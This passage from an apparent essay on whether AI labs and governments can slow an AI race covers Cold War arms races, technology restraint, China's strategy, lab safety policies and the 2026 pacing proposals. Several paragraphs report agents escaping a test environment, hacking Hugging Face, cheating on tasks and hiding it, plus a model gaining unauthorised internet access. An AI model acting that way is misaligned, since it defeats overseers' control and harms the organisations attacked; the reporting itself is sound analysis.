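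Even so, the claim that the United States had "no choice" was too strong. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could have waited. He held that its atomic bombs would have protected it, and that if the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb first, it could have caught up before they had enough hydrogen bombs to matter. York's argument works only if the country in second place has time to catch up, which people who expect AI to give a decisive strategic advantage deny.

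The missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead over the United States in the late 1950s, did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence predicted in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. In September 1961, analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number ready to fire was apparently about four, fewer than the United States already had.

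The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though analysts had shown that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have built so many if it had known what the Soviets were planning, and that its build-up had influenced theirs. By 1972, about ten years after the analysts' finding, the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles, well above the American total.

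With biological weapons, the mistake was instead to underestimate a rival. President Nixon gave them up in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, and many American officials assumed that the Soviets would keep to the 1972 convention. The Soviet Union broke it by setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation, as part of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

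Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he inspected their old facilities and found them abandoned or converted. So Soviet scientists were using "if we don't, others will" to justify a race against a country that had stopped more than twenty years earlier.

The rival really was going ahead in two of these cases, the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons. Four famous examples are too few to show how often such fears come true, but they show that governments can misjudge a rival for a long time and that a rival's capability is a poor guide to its intentions. Germany could have started a large atomic bomb project but did not. The Soviets could have built hundreds of missiles by 1961 but chose to wait for a better design.

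The harm from misjudging a rival also varied. The United States lost very little from the Soviet germ programme, because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. False fears of a German bomb and a missile gap had larger effects, because they helped to produce arsenals that lasted for decades.

### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have held back from technologies more often than we tend to think. We overlook these cases because technologies that were never built are hard to notice. Nuclear weapons are a good example of both restraint and racing. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. In an earlier article on arms control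 for military AI, Maas concluded that domestic politics, shared norms and small groups of experts can each slow the spread of a weapon that states have strong reasons to want.

AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, collects cases in which people had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology and did not. Its detailed studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Grace's own list includes a vaccine against group A streptococcus. From 1979 until the mid-2000s an American regulation kept the bacterium out of vaccines, although it was killing about 500,000 people a year by the end of that period. The case shows that a rule can stop valuable work for a generation, which is also a reason to doubt that restraint is always wise.

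Both researchers looked for restraint, so their cases can't show how common it is. They can show that it is possible, and under what conditions. Four of the best-known cases differ considerably:

| Technology | Incentive | What held it back | For how long | Who defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Children for infertile people, fame | Danger to the child, revulsion, national bans | Since 1997 | Nobody, as far as is known |
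| Heritable genome editing | Preventing inherited disease, possibly enhancement | Danger to the child, national bans, scientists' disapproval | Since about 2012, with one breach | He Jiankui, 2018 |
| Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientific prizes, new drugs | A voluntary pause, then safety rules | About seven months | Nobody known during the pause |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | Doubtful military value, revulsion, a treaty | Since 1975 | The Soviet Union, Iraq and others |

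Scottish researchers announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. A company linked to the Raëlian sect claimed one in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. The method has improved since then. Companies will clone a pet dog for around $50,000, and in 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys. But to get those two, they had transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to 21 surrogate mothers. With adult cells, which would be needed to copy a living person, 181 embryos led to two births, and both monkeys soon died. Laws and revulsion discourage human cloning, but a doctor would also need dozens of women willing to risk failed pregnancies, when most infertile couples can use safer methods.

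Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit. It has a medical purpose, and one scientist is known to have gone ahead with it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Chinese scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. In arguments about AI, China is usually the country that would go ahead if others held back, but in this case it punished a citizen who did.

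Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that about 75 countries prohibited creating gene-edited babies and that none clearly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has also barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. But in 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, which Cathy Tie co-founded, began to prepare for gene-edited babies. Preventive raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will not try to create a child unless its research shows that the method is safe. Even if one of these start-ups succeeds abroad, restraint will have delayed a supposedly unstoppable technology by perhaps fifteen or twenty years.

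Gene splicing promised much larger commercial rewards, and scientists paused it only briefly. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone experiments that might create bacteria with new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer viruses. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into conditions for its grants in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

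Scientists came under pressure to break the rules as soon as there was money to be made. In 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco, racing a group at Harvard to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that had not yet been approved. The scientists later destroyed the material and repeated the work following the rules. Regulators approved human insulin from bacteria in 1982, so the pause hardly delayed the first important product. The pause probably held because the field was small, its members knew one another and depended on the same few funders and journals, and they were giving up only some of their experiments for a limited time.

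Rivals did go ahead with supersonic airliners. In 1963 Kennedy proposed an American one, largely because Britain and France were building Concorde, but Congress stopped the funding in 1971 over its cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Britain and France carried on, and 14 Concordes entered service, all with their own national airlines. The Soviet version carried passengers for less than a year. People who predicted that others would build the aircraft were right, but the United States lost very little by not building one.

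### Is AI too profitable, or too easy to hide?

The obvious objection is that these technologies were less profitable than AI or easier to detect. The point about profit is strong. Nobody has earned $17 billion in a quarter from cloning humans, and among the four cases in the table, scientists resumed soonest where the commercial prospects were best. Biological weapons were also less useful to armies than they sound, because wind can blow them the wrong way and a country with nuclear weapons has little need of them.

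Some countries have still given up a valuable technology. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, during an energy crisis, after decades of public opposition. But China went on building reactors, so Germany's choice did not stop the technology. Lasting worldwide restraint with a profitable technology is much harder to find than restraint by a single country.

AI also lacks a clear line to stop at. Human cloning has one, because a cloned child either exists or does not, and a doctor earns nothing from partial progress. AI advances through the small, profitable steps that Kurzweil described, so a rule would have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line, perhaps at an amount of computing power. Developers would then have good reason to work just below it.

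The part about detection is much weaker. Biopreparat could hide its weapons work because a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes anthrax. The data centres that frontier AI needs are much harder to hide. Being able to spot them does not help once someone has copied a finished model, and it will help less as training gets cheaper, but it might still help during the most important years.

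### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars in government money for OpenAI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* takes the story from the *New Yorker* and adds that one official concluded the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". China did publish a plan that year to lead the world in AI by 2030, but this was very different from a secret crash programme.

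The best-known critic of the race story is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay he wrote with the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China in 2025, accepts that China and the United States compete but denies that they are competing for AGI. It argues that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national priority. The leaders wanted AI in factories and offices, to help the economy grow without relying on cheap exports. According to the essay, the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used fear of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

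Chinese policy documents mostly fit this account. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term can simply mean AI with many uses. Perhaps most importantly, the government has not tried to gather the country's chips into one project, which a serious state programme would need. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, says the new plan centralises control over where companies build data centres. That could make such a project easier later, but Osaji describes the purpose as making AI cheap enough to give away and export.

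*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It found neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It also doubted that the US government had raced consistently, since it had repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The paper quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

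These sources are less independent than they look. The Transformer article draws on a study that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the October paper relies on his work for its central claim about China. Their evidence on official plans is easy to check and quite persuasive. They offer less evidence about Chinese companies, and the essay in The Wire China is now more than a year old.

Several Chinese companies want AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's primary objective. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on computing over three years. A month earlier the state-owned Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years. American companies, however, spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and funding an AI industry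 does not necessarily mean funding a project to build superintelligence. Specialist Chinese developers have far less money. Zhipu, one of the most ambitious, has raised around $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Companies in China are also discussing AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement a very plain idea. Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to have started believing in AGI but not in superintelligence. That distinction may not matter much, because a company that automates its own research could reach superintelligence without planning to. Kurzweil also expected companies to reach it unplanned, by selling slightly better products.

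### Three months behind

Chinese developers are close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he looked up when a closed model on public sale had first reached the same score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

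By the same measure, Chinese developers seem to be catching up. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The last figure slightly overstates Moonshot's lag, because Raschka counts from the day a company publishes the weights. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), customers could use the model twelve days earlier, from 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. Another index then ranked the model behind only one American model. For comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first atomic bomb.

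Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back more progress than Chinese ones, the true gap is larger. Moonshot is also short of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve them all.

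If every American company stopped tomorrow and the Chinese ones continued at their present speed, publicly available AI would reach each new level of ability about three months later, by Raschka's figures. Such a short delay would largely confirm the futility claim, at least for the United States acting alone.

But the calculation assumes that Chinese companies would advance just as fast without American companies ahead of them. They can now read American papers, learn from the answers of American models and avoid approaches that have already failed. Without new American models to learn from, they would have to make the next advances themselves, with fewer chips. The lag shows how quickly they can match what others have already done, so the delay might be much longer than three months. Nobody knows how much longer, and Moonshot's recent models are good enough to suggest that its researchers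 can do a lot on their own.

According to an essay for the Lowy Institute, Chinese efforts are "doggedly in pursuit" and could follow closely if American laboratories reached superintelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that an American lead would last, but a much weaker reason to think that China would reach it first if the Americans held back.

A single company would achieve less by abstaining. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading American companies at the frontier, against a changing group of dozens in China. If Moonshot stopped, DeepSeek or Zhipu would probably take its customers within weeks, and only the Chinese government could stop all the Chinese companies.

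### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders talk about AI as something to share. According to Xinhua, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that its development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in September, after Amodei proposed a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. Chen also quotes a Chinese industry analyst as saying that the United States would not constrain China's progress. China was unlikely to accept a slowdown whose stated purpose was to keep it behind.

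Some of the talk of a race comes from China, which counts against the claim that Americans invented the whole story. Zhou Li, in a commentary published that month by a Chinese reading club, described major countries as competing fiercely for the commanding heights of AI and celebrated the narrowing gap with the United States. But Zhou was writing about cheap models, energy and market share, so the commentary fits the view that China is running a different race. The historian Niall Ferguson sees less difference, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) he describes the contest between the two superpowers as "barely controlled", restrained only by money and physical limits.

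Public statements are weak evidence of whether a rival is going ahead. Khrushchev claimed missiles he did not have, and later Soviet leaders falsely denied having germ weapons. Officials' fears may be more revealing, especially fears about the Chinese Communist Party's survival. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

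By November, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, had warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, as calling this the strongest such language in an outlet this authoritative. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it did not call for slowing AI development. But a government that thinks superintelligence could escape its control has a selfish reason not to build it, and the Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones.

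None of these statements commits China to stopping if the United States does. The two governments had begun to discuss safeguards by then, but Chinese officials still described rapid development as a national interest. There is fairly good evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back if it took the lead, since nobody has yet offered it an agreement that would test this.

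American talk of a race may already be making restraint harder in China. According to Transformer, a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the American plan to seek "global dominance" in AI had made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

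## Can competing AI companies slow down?

Nobody has tested whether China would hold back in return for American restraint. The leading American companies faced their own test in 2026, when the people running them said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Anyone who thinks competition keeps companies from slowing down would expect little to follow, because a company that takes more care gives its rivals time to get ahead. Some of the best evidence that competition has this effect comes from biology.

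### Rushed proteins

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The scientists deposit each shape in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with the dates they collected their data and submitted the result. The archive also scores how sharp the data are and how well the finished model fits them. These scores measure the quality of the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

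Hill and Stein counted a protein as the subject of a race if separate teams had worked on its structure at the same time. Because they could identify races only afterwards, they also estimated how attractive each protein had looked at the start. They did this by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts known in advance, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

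The promising proteins were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race, though the chance rose only from about 6% to about 10%. Scientists finished their structures roughly two and a half months sooner than those of unpromising proteins, which typically took about 22 months. The structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to around the bottom quarter.

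When Hill and Stein allowed for the size of the proteins, in case promising ones were harder to solve, the gap in quality shrank by only a tenth. Individual scientists also did worse on their own most promising projects. Among publicly funded groups that tried to map as many proteins as possible and seldom published papers, quality fell less as the proteins became more promising. In a survey experiment covering several fields, scientists who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

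The publicly funded groups also submitted their structures about a year sooner on average, partly because they did not write a paper first. Their proteins were simpler, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a race is not always the fastest way to share results.

AI companies have far more to gain from winning than biologists do, so they may sacrifice more quality for speed. The more important difference is that biologists can replace a bad protein structure. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, and Hill and Stein estimate that this extra work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI company can't count on a second attempt if a rushed model escapes its control.

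### Safety rules with rivals in them

Several AI companies account for competitive pressure in their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities. In a footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add only a little to the total risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

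OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, with several conditions. Before relaxing its rules, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce what it was doing, and check that the looser rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

This reasoning is sound for some dangers. If one company's chatbot already gives anyone usable instructions for making a poison, a second chatbot that does the same adds little harm. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second badly controlled model adds another chance of disaster. If two such models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19%, so the second company has nearly doubled it. The clauses also allow a company to relax when a rival is careless but do not oblige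 it to do more when a rival is careful.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped its general promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

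Anthropic promised regular published risk reports instead. According to *Time*, it still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. So a company founded to be more careful than its rivals had concluded that it could stop only if it was ahead of them.

### The summer's warnings

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI's improvement without halting it. That day it had 1,134 signatories (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

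The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, because each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that no one was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Some signatories were senior enough to slow their own company's research, so their request suggests that even people near the top of these companies feel unable to act alone.

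Three weeks later, on 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

The same summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Martin, the agents organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. The economic damage was small, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

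### Amodei's three steps

That fear was one of two reasons he gave for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer. He had seen little sense in proposals for a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could put extra time to very good use.

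| Step | What would happen | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get access like employees', check that the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents | Anthropic committed itself at once and asked governments to require it of others |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The other companies, with government help on the legal side |
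| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify them | The United States, China and others |

Only the first step bound Anthropic. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they make it possible to check a later promise to slow down, which is why Amodei put them first. As of 12 September, Anthropic had not committed to delaying any model.

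Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators and that it would delay selling shares to the public because of safety concerns.

Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. His description is closer to a trust dilemma, because assurance would not help in a real prisoner's dilemma. If Martin is right about what the companies want, inspectors who can provide that assurance would be very useful.

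Some commentators doubt the companies' motives or their ability to follow through. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slower one, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone protects whoever is ahead, although a leader that slows down alone loses some of its lead. Karpf also argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

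Those forces included the two governments that mattered most. Trump said the next day that he wanted to keep the American lead, and China's Foreign Ministry condemned a proposal meant to preserve that lead.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to slow down together also risk breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, their customers are left with worse products for longer, and a court might see the agreement as similar to price fixing. Each company may still slow down by itself, even after watching a rival do so, as long as they haven't agreed to do it.

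About a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement exists, because executives can publicly favour the same policy without agreeing to carry it out.

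Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court answered that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for a particular market. Judges might be more willing to accept a narrow technical standard, such as a common test for whether a model can escape its test environment, than a shared limit on the speed of development.

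Antitrust rules are strict for good reasons. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. A general permission for AI companies to agree on the pace of their work could also let them jointly delay expensive safety measures.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Without an exemption, each company can still admit evaluators, delay its own models and support a law that binds all of them, because none of these steps requires a private agreement. But if the companies want to agree on a common speed limit before Congress acts, they need protection from antitrust law. A reassuring letter from the Justice Department would not stop private plaintiffs like these four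 from suing. Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements and gives the companies taking part a defence against antitrust suits. Constantin notes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for an exemption. Since 2004 they have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful.

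Antitrust law is especially awkward in a trust dilemma. The natural way out is for one company to offer to slow down if the others do, and for the others to accept, but that exchange would give a plaintiff very strong evidence of an agreement.

AI companies would have taken a serious legal risk by trying to slow down together in 2026, so the lack of a joint slowdown that year is only weak evidence that they would have refused one.

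### Eleven days without training

On 20 September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it resumed on 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

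This is the clearest counterexample of the year to the claim that no company can stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI had no agreement with anyone, and its closest competitors were at most a few months behind. OpenAI does not seem to have lost much, since in mid-November the testing company Artificial Analysis still ranked its GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two best models.

However, eleven days is a short time, and OpenAI was repairing a fault that could have hurt it directly, because another escape might have brought lawsuits and regulators. A company that stops to protect itself might not stop for months over a danger that falls mostly on other people.

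OpenAI's business also continued during the pause. On 29 September, while training was still suspended, Altman presented new products designed to work more persistently and independently, including a personal assistant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. During Altman's speech, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the report is right, employees saw the danger well before the company was willing to pause training.

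### A hotline and an accord

When Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit in September, the two countries took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later applauded. It is a very small version of his third step. Washington could learn through a hotline that a Chinese model has escaped, but not whether China is training a stronger one, which a government would need to know before it slowed down. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down wider cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

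On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that developers should set up. They should monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should make sure the problems they find get fixed.

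None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The accord may still be useful. The leaders of Nvidia and Meta had not endorsed Amodei's essay in its first 24 hours, and a board that receives an auditor's written warning will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could build some of the trust they lack. But a voluntary accord does not change antitrust law, so they will have to be careful about discussing the pace of development at those meetings.

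### The fourteen-day speed limit

AI companies kept releasing new models quickly in October and November. Anthropic released its strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis said Google's releases were speeding up. In November, METR, the nonprofit that had placed evaluators inside Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

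These releases are a poor test of the September promises, because the companies had probably begun work on the models before they made the promises. Spending plans cover a longer period, and the $895 billion of commitments that Anthropic disclosed in early November showed no sign of restraint.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also announced steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for the law. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the long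 first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Citing Reuters, he adds that Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days unimpressive. He had compared the September proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 but ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

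He assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of the length proposed for the law would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. In September Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by this calculation only the proposed law would come close to the delay he thinks is needed. Even that estimate may be too generous, because the company can continue research with its previous model during each wait.

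The six-week delay in pretraining is a larger concession. By Raschka's December figures, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind Anthropic, so the delay uses up a little less than half of that lead. Anthropic's American rivals are closer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is due to caution, because computers that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers. Evaluators with access to the company's plans might be able to tell.

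Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, whereas AI shares had fallen after the September essay. Perhaps investors now think some restraint is good for business, or they may have noticed, as Häggström did, that 14 days is a short time.

By early December the promises had reached very different stages:

| Proposal | What people said | What they signed | What they did |
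|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them | An accord asking for outside audits | Anthropic gave METR staff access like employees', and OpenAI agreed terms with four organisations |
| A slower frontier | Leaders of three rival companies agreed with Amodei | Nothing | OpenAI paused twice for up to two weeks, and Anthropic began a delay of at least six |
| A wait before new models help build their successors | Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days by law | Nothing | Anthropic adopted 14 days |
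| Cooperation with China | Amodei and the employees asked for it | Nothing that limits development | The two governments took steps towards an incident hotline |

Each company that slowed down did so on its own, and stopped so briefly that no rival was likely to overtake it. These pauses show that competitors have some room for restraint, but not how they would behave once they began to fall behind because of it.

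A law would remove much of that difficulty within the United States, because it would bind every developer without requiring them to agree with each other. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have obeyed the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, though he thinks liability alone is not enough. In response to the objection about China, Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills that would tighten control over advanced chips.

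Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Until it does, Anthropic can abandon its 14-day rule, which it called an experiment, whenever it likes. Anthropic will find it harder to stick to the delay to its next model if Google or OpenAI releases something clearly better before January.

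## Is it wrong if someone else would do it anyway?

If Google or OpenAI released something better in January and Anthropic then dropped its delay, that would show that restraint was futile, but not that taking part was permissible. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether the second follows from the first, mostly using examples from weapons research and the arms trade.

### George and the keener chemist

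In his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams attacks the theory that the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness overall. One of his examples is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, he says, the post will go to someone with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

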